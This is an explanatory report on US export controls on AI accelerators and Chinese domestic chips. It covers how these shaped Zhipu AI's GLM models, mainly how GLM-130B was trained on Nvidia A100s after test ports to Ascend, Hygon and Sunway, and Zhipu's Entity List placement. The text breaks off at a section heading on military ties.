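# Export controls, Chinese accelerators and Zhipu AI's training strategy

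## What does a large training run need from its chips, and what may China buy?

Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai in English, is a Beijing company that develops the GLM (General Language Model) family of large language models and publishes the weights of most of them for anyone to download. It started in 2019 with technology from Tsinghua University and has traded in Hong Kong as Knowledge Atlas Technology since 8 January 2026, according to News Anyway's *Z.ai Ox Alpha Model's Secret Run Breaks OpenRouter Records* (2026). In 2022, Zhipu and Tsinghua released GLM-130B, a bilingual English and Chinese model with 130 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). GLM-4.5, released in July 2025, has 355 billion parameters but uses only 32 billion at a time. The newest model, GLM-5.4, was released on 23 November 2026. It has about 750 billion parameters, according to Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表。新アーキテクチャ「Loop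 Transformer」で推論能力を強化、ウェイトも安全性対策後公開か* (2026). Zhipu first offered it through a subscription for programmers, as TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) reported, and plans to publish the weights after further safety work.

For most of this period, the United States has restricted which AI chips anyone in China may buy. In January 2025 it also added Zhipu to its Entity List, which lists organisations that need a licence to receive goods under US export rules. The country-wide restrictions set numerical limits on particular properties of a chip, so their effect on a company like Zhipu depends on how each property affects training.

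### Speed, memory, links and software

To train a language model, engineers feed it text in batches, measure how badly it predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one), and adjust every parameter slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this many thousands of times. Nearly all the work is matrix multiplication, and an accelerator is a chip built for that. Manufacturers rate accelerators in floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. Nvidia's A100, a standard training chip from 2020 until about 2023, peaks at 312 trillion per second, or 312 TFLOP/s, in 16-bit arithmetic. Training runs often reach 30 to 50 percent of the peak, because the arithmetic units wait for data the rest of the time.

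Training needs a lot of memory, and a chip's memory limits how much of a model it can hold. In a common recipe, each parameter takes 16 bytes: 2 for its 16-bit value, 2 for its gradient (the direction and size of the next adjustment), and 12 for a more precise copy of the value and two running averages. A model with 100 billion parameters fills 1.6 terabytes before it has processed any text, which is all the memory of twenty 80-gigabyte A100s. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read its own memory, also matters because slow reads leave the arithmetic units idle.

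Because the model does not fit on one chip, the chips have to exchange data constantly. Engineers may split each matrix across the chips in a server, and those chips then swap partial results several times in every layer of the model. Engineers also run many copies of the model in parallel on different text, and the copies must average their gradients after each batch. Nvidia chips in the same server exchange data over a fast connection called NVLink, while data between servers travels over a slower network.

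The fourth requirement is software. Programmers write models in a framework such as PyTorch, which runs them using small programs (kernels) heavily tuned for the particular chip, and a communication library moves data between chips. Nvidia's software platform, CUDA, had these parts long before the first large language models, and most published training code is written for it. A team that switches to another maker's chip may have to rewrite kernels, find out why some of them run slowly, and check that the results are still correct.

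Training demands more of the links between chips and of the software than serving (running the finished model to answer users) does. Serving the 100-billion-parameter model requires only enough memory for its weights, 200 gigabytes at 16 bits, plus some working space. Three or four A100s can hold that, and each such group works independently, so if one breaks down, the rest keep answering. In a training run, thousands of chips advance in lockstep, so a slow link delays all of them and one faulty chip can stop the run. The software work is also narrower in serving, because engineers can tune a handful of kernels for a model whose structure no longer changes, then compare the answers with those from an Nvidia chip. Training adds the calculation of gradients and weeks of continuous operation, during which small numerical errors can build up until the model stops improving.

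Serving a very large model also takes many chips, so the links between them matter there too. Serving often depends most on memory bandwidth, since a chip has to read the weights it uses at every step of generating an answer.

### Parameters, number formats and compute

GLM-130B is a dense model, meaning that it uses all of its parameters for every token. GLM-4.5 is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. Most of its layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. MoE models therefore have two sizes, total parameters (all those the model stores) and activated parameters (those it uses for any one token). The smaller the activated share, the sparser the model. Sparsity reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed, because all the experts must be stored. It also adds traffic on the links between chips, because the experts sit on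 different chips and each token's data has to travel to the right ones and back.

The number format changes the load on every part of the chip. FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 has coarser steps and covers a much wider range of magnitudes, which makes overflow, a frequent cause of failed runs, much less likely. FP8 uses 8 bits, so it halves memory use and data traffic. It also doubles peak speed on chips with FP8 circuits, which Nvidia's H100 has but the A100 lacks. INT4 uses 4 bits and is mainly used to fit finished models onto fewer chips. At INT4, the weights of the 100-billion-parameter model shrink to 50 gigabytes and fit on a single A100. Each reduction in bits loses precision, which training tolerates less well than serving.

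A rule of thumb gives the arithmetic in a training run:

training compute (in FLOP) ≈ 6 × activated parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per activated parameter. Each one takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations when the gradients are calculated.

Training a hypothetical MoE model with 100 billion total parameters, 10 billion of them activated per token, on 1 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP. An A100 at 40 percent of its peak does about 125 TFLOP/s, so the run takes about 134,000 chip-hours, or five and a half days on 1,000 chips. A dense model with 100 billion parameters would need the same 1.6 terabytes of memory but take ten times as long to train.

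The formula leaves out some of the computation that relates tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. It also assumes that the model uses each activated parameter once per token. But GLM-5.4 runs 28 of its layers twice, according to Mynavi News, so the parameters in those layers count double.

### Which chips the US rules covered, 2022 to 2025

The restrictions began on 26 August 2022, when the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the A100 and its successor, the H100, to China. The requirement also covered any future chip that matched the A100 in both peak performance and chip-to-chip connection speed, as ITPro's *US imposes sanctions on Nvidia's chip sales in China* reported. Nvidia had about $400 million of Chinese orders for that quarter.

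On 7 October the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the export rules, turned this into a general control. The rule covered chips that exceeded 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and could also send data to other chips at 600 gigabytes per second, as Kendler (2022) explained to exporters in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*. BIS adopted a presumption of denial for most buyers in China, meaning it refuses a licence unless there is a strong reason to grant it. The A100, with 312 TFLOP/s and 600 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth, barely met both tests, while the H100, with 989 TFLOP/s and 900 GB/s, far exceeded them.

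The controls covered only chips that met both tests, so Nvidia slowed the links and left the 16-bit arithmetic alone. The A800 was an A100 with NVLink cut from 600 to 400 GB/s, and the H800 was an H100 with NVLink cut from 900 to 400 GB/s. (The H800 also lost most of its 64-bit speed, which matters for physics simulations but hardly at all for language models.) Moving the same data between chips in a server takes 1.5 times as long on the A800 as on the A100, and 2.25 times as long on the H800 as on the H100. This slows the exchange of partial results within layers and, in MoE models, the traffic to and from experts. A whole training run slows by less than those ratios, because chips can calculate while they exchange data and the network between servers was unchanged. A team that arranged its training around the slower links could get most of an H100's performance from an H800.

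The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this route in October 2023. It dropped link speed as a test and, to prevent new workarounds, replaced it with what it described as a limit on either performance or "performance density". Performance is measured as total processing performance (TPP), roughly the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in the format. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Export Compliance Daily set out the thresholds. The main category covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if the density is 5.92 or more. A second category covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

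The A800 comes to 312 × 16 = 4,992 and the H800 to about 15,800, so the new rule covered both. BIS also extended the licence requirement to the overseas branches of companies headquartered in China, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*.

Nvidia's next product for China was the H20. Its peak is 148 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold. On an H100-sized chip of 814 square millimetres, that is a density of 2.9, just under the 3.2 threshold. This time Nvidia reduced only the arithmetic speed. The H20 has the full 900 GB/s of NVLink and, at 96 gigabytes, more memory than the H100, with faster access to it. Work that depends on arithmetic takes up to 6.7 times as long as on an H800. At 40 percent of peak, training the invented model above would take less than two days on 1,000 H800s and nearly twelve on 1,000 H20s. The real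 gap is probably a little narrower, since slow arithmetic units are easier to keep supplied with data. Serving slows down much less, and the H20 can even beat the H800 at generating answers one token after another, where speed depends on memory bandwidth.

In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that it would need a licence for the H20 as well, as Fortune (2025) reported. The Trump administration reversed course in July and promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of the revenue from the sales. By then Chinese regulators were questioning the H20's security and discouraging companies from buying it, the first time the Chinese government had restrained purchases of a chip that the US was willing to let Nvidia export.

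### The H200 and the position in late 2026

In December 2025 President Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, an H100 with 141 gigabytes of faster memory and no reductions for export. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote the decision into the regulations in January 2026. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials judge an application case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 meets both limits, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of about 4,800 GB/s. The B200, from Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, exceeds the TPP limit at around 36,000.

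The exporter must also certify that shipments of a product to China and Macau do not exceed half of what US customers have received, and that American orders will not be delayed. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. Buyers must also keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely, a condition relevant to companies on the US Entity List, such as Zhipu.

Between December 2025 and May 2026 the US administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to congressional committee figures reported in Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). In the spring about ten Chinese firms had permission to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Nvidia had not delivered any. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* attributes the lack of deliveries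 to guidance from the Chinese government, which was promoting domestic chips and reportedly feared hidden vulnerabilities in the American ones.

Beijing later allowed some imports. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that by November 2026 several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland. CNA also cites an earlier report that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 in total, for training, with Chinese processors preferred for serving. Because of the shortage, the unofficial price of a server with eight H200s had tripled in a year to more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) by the end of October.

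Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper chips (the generation of the H100 and H200) to China in its third quarter, but told analysts on 17 November that it was no longer shipping them. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that the company gave no reason. Large Chinese buyers can still order a lesser product, the RTX Pro 5500 graphics card. According to CNA, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of these cards at a combined list price of over $35 billion, or roughly $12,000 each.

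Chinese companies had also been able to use restricted chips by renting them. US rules controlled where chips were shipped but placed few limits on who could use them remotely, so a Chinese company could train a model on Nvidia hardware in Malaysia or Singapore. Washington had a broader licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, ready in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce it. The gap lasted until 19 November 2026, when a new BIS rule took effect. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked data centres count together towards the threshold, and that operators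 already above it have 90 days to obtain a licence. Chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, with an exception for US-owned customers.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* estimates that 12 million TPP equals the output of about 750 H100s or H200s. At 40 percent of peak performance, those chips could train the hypothetical model with 10 billion activated parameters in a little over two days. A run a hundred times larger would take them almost eight months. The threshold thus allows experiments and small models but makes a frontier-sized run on rented chips impractical without a licence.

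It is uncertain how firmly these limits will hold. The rule is interim and open for comment until January 2027. China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures if the United States enforces it (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*). The White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett has spoken of even tighter controls if the most advanced chips prove to have reached China (Global Times, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*). Some almost certainly have. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro with a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China, and on 3 December Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang told a Senate committee that he believed smuggling was happening. The legal limits therefore show which chips a Chinese company could buy openly, but not which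 chips it had.

### Chinese accelerators

Three Chinese chip families appear in Zhipu's history. Huawei's Ascend chips, which it calls neural processing units (NPUs), are the main domestic rival to Nvidia's. They run on CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA software. Programmers can use CANN through Huawei's MindSpore framework or through PyTorch with an adapter.

Hygon calls its accelerators DCUs. Their toolkit, DTK, derives from the open ROCm software of the American chipmaker AMD. ROCm's programming interface closely follows CUDA, so much existing code needs only modest changes to run, though it won't necessarily run fast. Sunway processors come from China's national supercomputing programme. They are general many-core processors with their own compilers and threading library, and they differ greatly from the hardware for which most AI software was written.

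The table gives peak speeds for ordinary 16-bit matrix arithmetic. The figures for the Chinese chips are approximate, and some of the chips come in several versions.

| Chip | Peak 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (80 GB) | 312 | 80 | 2.0 | CUDA |
| Nvidia H800 | 989 | 80 | 3.35 | CUDA |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 96 | 4.0 | CUDA |
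| Huawei Ascend 910 (2019) | 256 | 32 | 1.2 | CANN |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | about 320 | 64 | 1.6 | CANN |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 750–780 | 128 | 3.2 | CANN |
| Hygon DCU K100 AI | about 190 | 64 | 0.9 | DTK |
| Sunway SW26010-Pro | about 55 | 96 | 0.3 | Sunway compilers |

On paper, the Ascend 910B is comparable to an A100 with somewhat less memory. The 910C, which joins two processor dies in one package, has about three quarters of the H800's arithmetic speed and five times the H20's. So when a Chinese company preferred the H20 to the 910C for training, the reason was more likely CUDA, reliability or chip supply; it cannot have been arithmetic speed. Neither the 910B nor the 910C has FP8 circuits. Huawei's 2025 roadmap adds them in the next generation, the Ascend 950. The Hygon DCUs on sale in 2022 were weaker than the one in the table and had 32 gigabytes of memory.

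US rules limit the supply of these chips too. The controls of October 2022 cover foreign-made chips of Chinese design that exceed the thresholds, so a designer such as Huawei cannot simply order them from a factory in Taiwan. They also restrict the tools that Chinese factories could use to make advanced logic chips, at 16 or 14 nanometres and below. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor in most AI accelerators. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2025) announced stricter checks on foundries and packaging companies to stop them from supplying restricted buyers through intermediaries.

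Chinese companies can make up for slower chips by using more of them. The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* quotes an investor who considers the extra power and cost affordable, given China's cheap electricity and state subsidies for the chips. But using more chips in a training run also means more traffic between them and more parts that can fail, so the run depends more on the links and the software. Huawei said in September 2026 that its next generation would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of plan.

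## Which chips trained GLM-130B, and what did support for Hygon and Ascend amount to?

GLM-130B's developers trained it on Nvidia A100s. They also got their training code to run on Huawei's Ascend 910, Hygon's DCUs and Sunway processors, but used these Chinese chips only for tests before the actual training run. They have advertised all four platforms ever since. The main record of the tests is *GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a technical paper that includes a short history of the project and a month-by-month list of its problems.

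### The search for a machine

Tsinghua's Knowledge Engineering Group (KEG), the laboratory behind the GLM models, conceived GLM-130B in December 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was closed and worked mainly in English. KEG wanted a dense model of the same class that worked in both English and Chinese and that anyone could download and run on one server. No organisation was willing to sponsor such a large project and then give the result away.

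In January 2022 a sponsor provided a few GPUs for test runs, and the engineers soon realised they had badly underestimated the task. Training a model with 100 billion parameters was very different from training one with 10 billion. Hardware failed at random so often that they had to test the machines before each run. Gradients exploded, the model took far more memory than expected, and training was much slower than they had calculated. PACMAN, a parallel-computing group at Tsinghua, helped them fix most of the bugs.

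By March the team was still short of computing power but got the chance to try Ascend, Hygon, Nvidia and Sunway machines. In *From GLM-130B to ChatGLM* (2023), Yuxiao Dong, one of the project's two leaders, thanks three organisations for computing power in this debugging phase: Sugon, which builds servers with Hygon chips; Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, which runs a large Ascend cluster; and the operators of the Sunway OceanLight supercomputer. He also lists the sizes of three test clusters but gives no size for Ascend.

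| Test cluster | Machines | Accelerators or processors | Network cards per machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 96 | 768 | two at 200 Gbit/s |
| Hygon DCU | 3,000 | 12,000 | four at 50 Gbit/s |
| Sunway SW26010-Pro | 8,192 | 8,192 | not listed |

On 26 April Zhipu agreed to sponsor the computing. After another week of tests, the team started the actual training run on 6 May, using 96 servers with eight 40-gigabyte A100s each, and finished on 3 July. Dong thanks the Jinan supercomputing centre for the run's computing power, while Zeng and colleagues name Zhipu as the GPU sponsor. Zhipu may have paid for servers that the centre operated.

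The work on Chinese chips therefore began because the team lacked a sponsor. The US government first restricted the A100 on 26 August 2022, almost eight weeks after the training run ended. KEG had already announced support for the four platforms in a blog post on 4 August. Several of the organisations involved were already on the US Entity List (Huawei, Sugon and Hygon since 2019, the Jinan centre since 2021), but Zeng and colleagues do not mention US rules in their history of the project. In May 2023, however, Dong listed the ban on A100 and H100 sales to China as part of the background to the group's work.

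### Porting the training code

The immediate difficulty was that each platform has its own operators, the basic routines, such as matrix multiplication, that a framework uses to build a model. For Sunway, the team had a library called swDeepSpeed, which Dong describes in *ChatGLM*, a set of slides from July 2023. It has the same programming interface as DeepSpeed, Microsoft's library for training across many chips, so a programmer could switch by changing one line of code. The library needed new Sunway versions of the communication between processors, of training in mixed number formats, and of ZeRO. ZeRO saves memory by dividing the optimiser's data (the precise copy of the parameters and the running averages) among the parallel copies of a model.

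Once the code ran, it was often slow. The team traced one slowdown to element-wise operators, which process each number in a vector separately, for example to add two vectors or apply a simple function to every entry. On one test platform, these operators were slow on large vectors, and GLM-130B represents each token as a vector of 12,288 numbers. They do very little arithmetic for each number read from memory, so fast matrix multiplication does not speed them up. A common remedy is to fuse several operators into one kernel that reads and writes the data only once. Dong puts the gain from fusion at about 10 percent of computing speed.

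Memory caused a longer chain of problems. The team divided each copy of the model in two ways. It split the matrices across four chips, and it split the layers into consecutive stages, each on its own group of chips. The chips cut a batch of text into micro-batches and pass them from stage to stage, as on an assembly line. At the start and end of each batch some stages have nothing to do. With *p* stages and *m* micro-batches, the idle share of the time is

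(*p* − 1) / (*m* + *p* − 1)

On the A100s, the team used 8 stages and 176 micro-batches, so the chips were idle for 7/183, or 3.8 percent, of the time. Each copy of the model took 4 × 8 = 32 chips, so the 768 chips held 24 copies. At one text sequence per micro-batch, that gives 24 × 176 = 4,224 sequences per batch, which matches the batch size Zeng and colleagues report.

Processors with less memory can hold fewer layers, so the model needs more stages. More stages need more micro-batches to keep the idle share low, which makes the batch larger. With 32 stages and 24 copies, for example, keeping the idle share at 3.8 percent would take about 780 micro-batches per copy, or a batch of almost 19,000 sequences. On one of the test machines the batch reached 12,000. Batches this large hurt training because the model adjusts its parameters only once per batch. At 2,048 tokens per sequence, 400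 billion tokens allow about 46,000 adjustments with batches of 4,224 but only about 16,000 with batches of 12,000. Zeng and colleagues found that the large batches harmed convergence, the steady fall of the prediction error.

They do not name the machine with too little memory, but Sunway is the most likely candidate. Its processor has 96 gigabytes of memory, split among six core groups with 16 gigabytes each, according to *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (2021). Programmers often run a separate process on each group, as in *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025). Weights and gradients take 4 bytes per parameter, or 520 gigabytes for GLM-130B. Divided among 32 processes, as on the A100s, that is about 16 gigabytes per process. This would have filled a core group's memory, leaving no room for intermediate results, while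 an A100 still had 24 gigabytes free.

The team also could not start a training job on more than 2,000 nodes. When a job starts, its processes, of which Dong mentions tens of thousands, have to contact one another over the network, and replies were getting stuck. After the engineers changed the Linux kernel's network settings, they could start jobs on 6,000 nodes. Only the Sunway cluster in Dong's list was that large, so this problem probably arose there too. The timeline leaves some doubt, because the team recorded both problems just before the offer of other clusters.

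Other runs worked mechanically but failed to converge. Zeng and colleagues count more than 30 failed trials at this scale. Some failed for numerical reasons, which I discuss with the choice of number format, and some because of the team's own mistakes. One run diverged after a week because the pipeline stages loaded data with different random seeds, so the last stage compared predictions for one set of texts with the answers for another. A similar bug prevented runs from resuming correctly after an interruption. Both bugs could have appeared on any hardware, so the long list of problems is not a fair measure of how hard the Chinese chips were to use. The A100s needed tuning as well. Their kernels worked best on square inputs, and the team found that sequences of 2,048 tokens suited the model's vectors of 12,288 numbers.

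### What "support" meant

Support for a chip could mean that the training code ran on it, that people could serve the finished model on it, or that the released model had been trained on it.

The evidence that the training code ran is good. Zeng and colleagues state that they made their algorithms "runnable across all the platforms" and call this a surprising achievement. They do not report how fast the code ran on the Chinese chips or how many tokens it processed. Dong later went further, saying that the team used the same framework to obtain matching training curves on clusters with three different architectures. Matching curves are a useful check, since a faulty kernel usually makes the error fall differently. But he does not name the architectures or give the length of the runs, and a short match cannot rule out small numerical errors that build up over weeks.

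In his earlier slides, Dong estimated how long each of the three clusters in the table would need to train a model of GPT-3's size. Sunway's 8,192 processors have a combined 16-bit peak of about 453,000 TFLOP/s, compared with 240,000 for the 768 A100s. But to use that speed, the team would have had to coordinate more than ten times as many processors across a network, and no published run of GLM-130B shows what fraction of the peak the Sunway processors could reach. It is also unclear whether the team could have had the Sunway machine to itself for two months. The team may have chosen A100s as much because Zhipu offered them as because of any weakness in the Chinese hardware.

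There is much less evidence for the claim about serving. Tsinghua KEG's *GLM-130B* blog post advertises training and inference on all four platforms. The project's code repository, *GLM-130B*, has the same line with the note "Will be released soon", which was still there in June 2026. All six hardware configurations in the setup instructions use Nvidia chips. The recommended software includes CUDA, and the faster version of the serving code relies on FasterTransformer, an Nvidia library. The repository has no instructions for Ascend, Hygon or Sunway, and the team apparently never released the code for them there. The team may well have served the model on Chinese chips internally, but outsiders had no published way to do so.

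The released model was not trained on Chinese chips. It is easy to see why some people think it was, because Dong's slides comparing GPT-3 with GLM-130B list Nvidia for GPT-3 and all four platforms for GLM-130B. Jie Tang, who led the project with Dong, still listed the Chinese chips among the model's platforms in his 2024 presentation *GLM*. Both acknowledge in the same presentations that the Chinese machines were for early debugging.

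The group did more with Ascend on CodeGeeX, a smaller model with 13 billion parameters that writes computer code. It trained CodeGeeX on Ascend 910s with about 850 billion tokens. This took 6 × 13 billion × 850 billion = 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, around a fifth of the compute for GLM-130B. Dong reports that tuning raised training efficiency by 257 percent on a single Ascend chip and by 299 percent on a thousand, so the first working version ran at only about a quarter of the tuned speed. A port that merely runs, as GLM-130B's did, may therefore be far from practical for a full training run.

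Zhipu's later support for Chinese chips is much broader. The company reports that GLM-5 supports seven Chinese chip families, including Ascend and Hygon, according to SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.1*.

### How hardware set the size and number format

The team settled on 130 billion parameters in April 2022 because a model of that size could run on a single server. The weights take 260 gigabytes in FP16, at two bytes per parameter. A server with eight 40-gigabyte A100s has 320 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 60 for intermediate results. A model the size of GPT-3 would need 350 gigabytes and would not fit.

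The training setup determined the number of layers. The team split the model into eight stages, with eight layers in the first and last stages and nine in each of the others, for a total of 70. The first and last stages have one layer fewer because they also have to hold the word embedding, a table with a vector for each of about 150,000 tokens. The team took the vector length of 12,288 from GPT-3, which gives about 12 × 12,288² = 1.81 billion parameters per layer. The embedding has almost exactly as many, 1.84 billion. According to Dong, this balancing saved about 10 percent of memory. The 70 layers and the embedding add up to roughly 129 billion parameters.

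Choosing FP16 over BF16 caused more problems. FP16 can represent numbers only up to 65,504, and in a large model the attention scores, which determine how strongly tokens influence one another, can exceed that. BF16 would have avoided this overflow, and the A100 supports it. BLOOM, an open model of similar size from the same year, used it. Zeng and colleagues say they rejected BF16 because it took about 15 percent more memory during training in their tests and because some other platforms did not support it. Their example is Nvidia's older V100, but the original Ascend 910 lacks BF16 too. In their list of lessons, they write that FP16 makes training less stable but allows training and inference on "diverse platforms". The choice of FP16 is probably the clearest effect the Chinese chips had on the finished model, although the wish to support older Nvidia hardware might have led to the same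 choice.

The team then spent months on the instability. It fixed the large attention scores by calculating the softmax step in 32-bit precision. It also adopted DeepNorm, which keeps the values in deep layers within bounds by multiplying each layer's input by √(2 × the number of layers), about 11.8 for GLM-130B, before adding the layer's output to it. Each layer therefore changes the running value only a little.

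A third fix dealt with the word embedding, whose gradients were often orders of magnitude larger than those of other layers early in training. The team replaced the embedding *E* in the calculation with

α*E* + (1 − α) × (*E*, treated as a constant)

The two parts add up to *E*, so the model's predictions do not change. But the gradient passes only through the first part, so setting α = 0.1 shrinks the gradient to a tenth of its size. With these changes, the final run diverged only three times, and shrinking the embedding gradient further helped each time.

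After training, the team reduced the weights to INT4, which cut the memory they need to about 70 gigabytes. The model could then run on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, and its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed at about 44.8 percent. KEG wanted university laboratories to be able to use the model, and many could afford these cards. Limited hardware thus influenced the design for both training and use, but the limit was money, and the design targeted only Nvidia cards.

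### How much compute the run took

GLM-130B is dense, so all its parameters count in the formula for training compute:

6 × 130 billion parameters × 400 billion tokens = 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP

GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, took almost exactly as much.

Zeng and colleagues report that the useful arithmetic amounted to 32.5 percent of the chips' peak. They also give a higher figure, 43.3 percent, which includes work that the chips did twice. To save memory, they discarded intermediate results and recalculated them when computing the gradients, which raises the arithmetic by a third. At 32.5 percent, 768 A100s perform 7.8 × 10¹⁶ useful operations per second:

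3.12 × 10²³ / (7.8 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 4 million seconds, or about 46 days

The run lasted 58 days, so utilisation averaged about 26 percent over the whole period. Zeng and colleagues mention many hardware failures, which, along with restarts and the smaller batches at the beginning, probably account for most of the missing 12 days. The run occupied the A100s for about 1.07 million chip-hours.

The paper's energy figure is consistent with training on A100s. Zeng and colleagues report that training used 442.4 megawatt-hours, which is exactly what 768 chips use in 60 days at 400 watts each, the A100's rated power. They evidently calculated the figure instead of metering it, and it leaves out the rest of the servers and the cooling.

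The team had the cluster for 60 days and tried to train on as many tokens as possible in that time. MMLU accuracy was still rising when training stopped. Tsinghua KEG used DeepMind's Chinchilla study, which examined how to divide compute between model size and data, to estimate that a model with 130 billion parameters should be trained on about 4 trillion tokens, ten times as many as GLM-130B was. At that ratio, the same compute would have suited a model with about 41 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens. The team had accepted a larger, undertrained model partly because it wanted to match GPT-3 and partly because the hardware for serving the model had set the upper limit on its size. KEG was looking for more sponsors to continue the training. Limited access to computing power was already holding back the GLM models before Washington restricted the A100.

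### WuDao and the earlier work on Sunway

In 2021, a year earlier, the group had built a much larger model, WuDao 2.0, with 1.75 trillion parameters. It was an MoE model, which KEG describes as a dense model with 4.8 billion parameters extended with 480 experts. If the router sends each token to only one or two experts, as was common at the time, the arithmetic per token stays close to that of the small dense model. But at 16 bytes per parameter, training WuDao 2.0 would take 28 terabytes of memory, about as much as 290 Sunway processors or 700 40-gigabyte A100s have in total.

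An MoE model with so many parameters suits a machine like Sunway's in one respect, because the machine has an enormous amount of memory spread over many fairly slow processors. WuDao is often said to have been trained on Sunway, but neither the GLM-130B paper nor KEG's blog post names the machine. The evidence is better for BaGuaLu, a related project that Tang cites in his 2024 slides. It used more than 37 million Sunway cores, and its authors included Tang, Aohan Zeng and several members of PACMAN who later worked on GLM-130B. At 390 cores per processor, that is about 96,000 processors, nearly twelve times as many as in the cluster on which the team tested GLM-130B. Tom's Hardware's *China Builds Brain-Scale AI Model Using ExaFLOPS Supercomputer* reported a model with 174 trillion parameters on the OceanLight machine. The project mainly demonstrated what the machine could train, and the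 group never released a finished model of that size.

This experience helps explain how the team got GLM-130B running on Sunway within a few months. It also shows that the group was building very sparse models before the United States restricted the A100. KEG wrote in a blog post that it chose a dense design for GLM-130B because MoE models performed worse than dense models with the same total number of parameters. But in the same post, KEG said it planned to add experts to GLM-130B and extend it to trillions of parameters.

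Some of the same researchers have continued the work on large MoE systems. In *BaGuaLu-2*, Zhai, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-style models with up to 1.04 trillion parameters on as many as 12,288 GPUs from a vendor they do not name.

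## What did the Entity List placement forbid, and what did it change?

The Entity List restricts exports to named buyers, unlike the country-wide controls, which restrict particular chips. On 16 January 2025, four days before the end of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Zhipu to the list. Sending the company American goods, software or technology now required a licence, which BIS would normally refuse. Zhipu already could not legally buy Nvidia's fastest chips, so the listing mainly affected products it had still been able to buy, such as slower Nvidia chips, ordinary servers and proprietary software. The listing also kept American investors out of the company until its shares began trading in Hong Kong.

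### The rule and the committee behind it

The notice in the Federal Register (2025) names Zhipu's parent company, Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology, and nine subsidiaries, five in Beijing and one each in Hangzhou, Nanjing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. BIS listed all ten on the grounds that they advance China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. Each entry requires a licence for "all items subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations, the main US export rules), with a presumption of denial. Goods already on their way on 16 January could still arrive without a licence until 18 February.

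The End-User Review Committee decides which companies are on the Entity List. The Commerce Department chairs it, and the State, Defense and Energy departments are members, along with the Treasury where appropriate. A majority can add a company, but removing one takes a unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a company on the list. To add a company, the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. This standard is much lower than the one for a criminal conviction.

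The committee does not have to publish the facts behind its decisions, and it published none about Zhipu. The notice names no military customer, contract or weapon. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025), doesn't name any either. In it, Under Secretary Alan Estevez spoke of "consequences for supporting the PRC's military modernization".

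Zhang (2025), in *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist*, counted 25 Chinese additions to the Entity List on the day Zhipu was listed, eleven of them linked to the chip company Sophgo. TechCentral described the listing as a last-minute measure that coincided with new rules to keep AI accelerators out of China.

### The dispute over military ties

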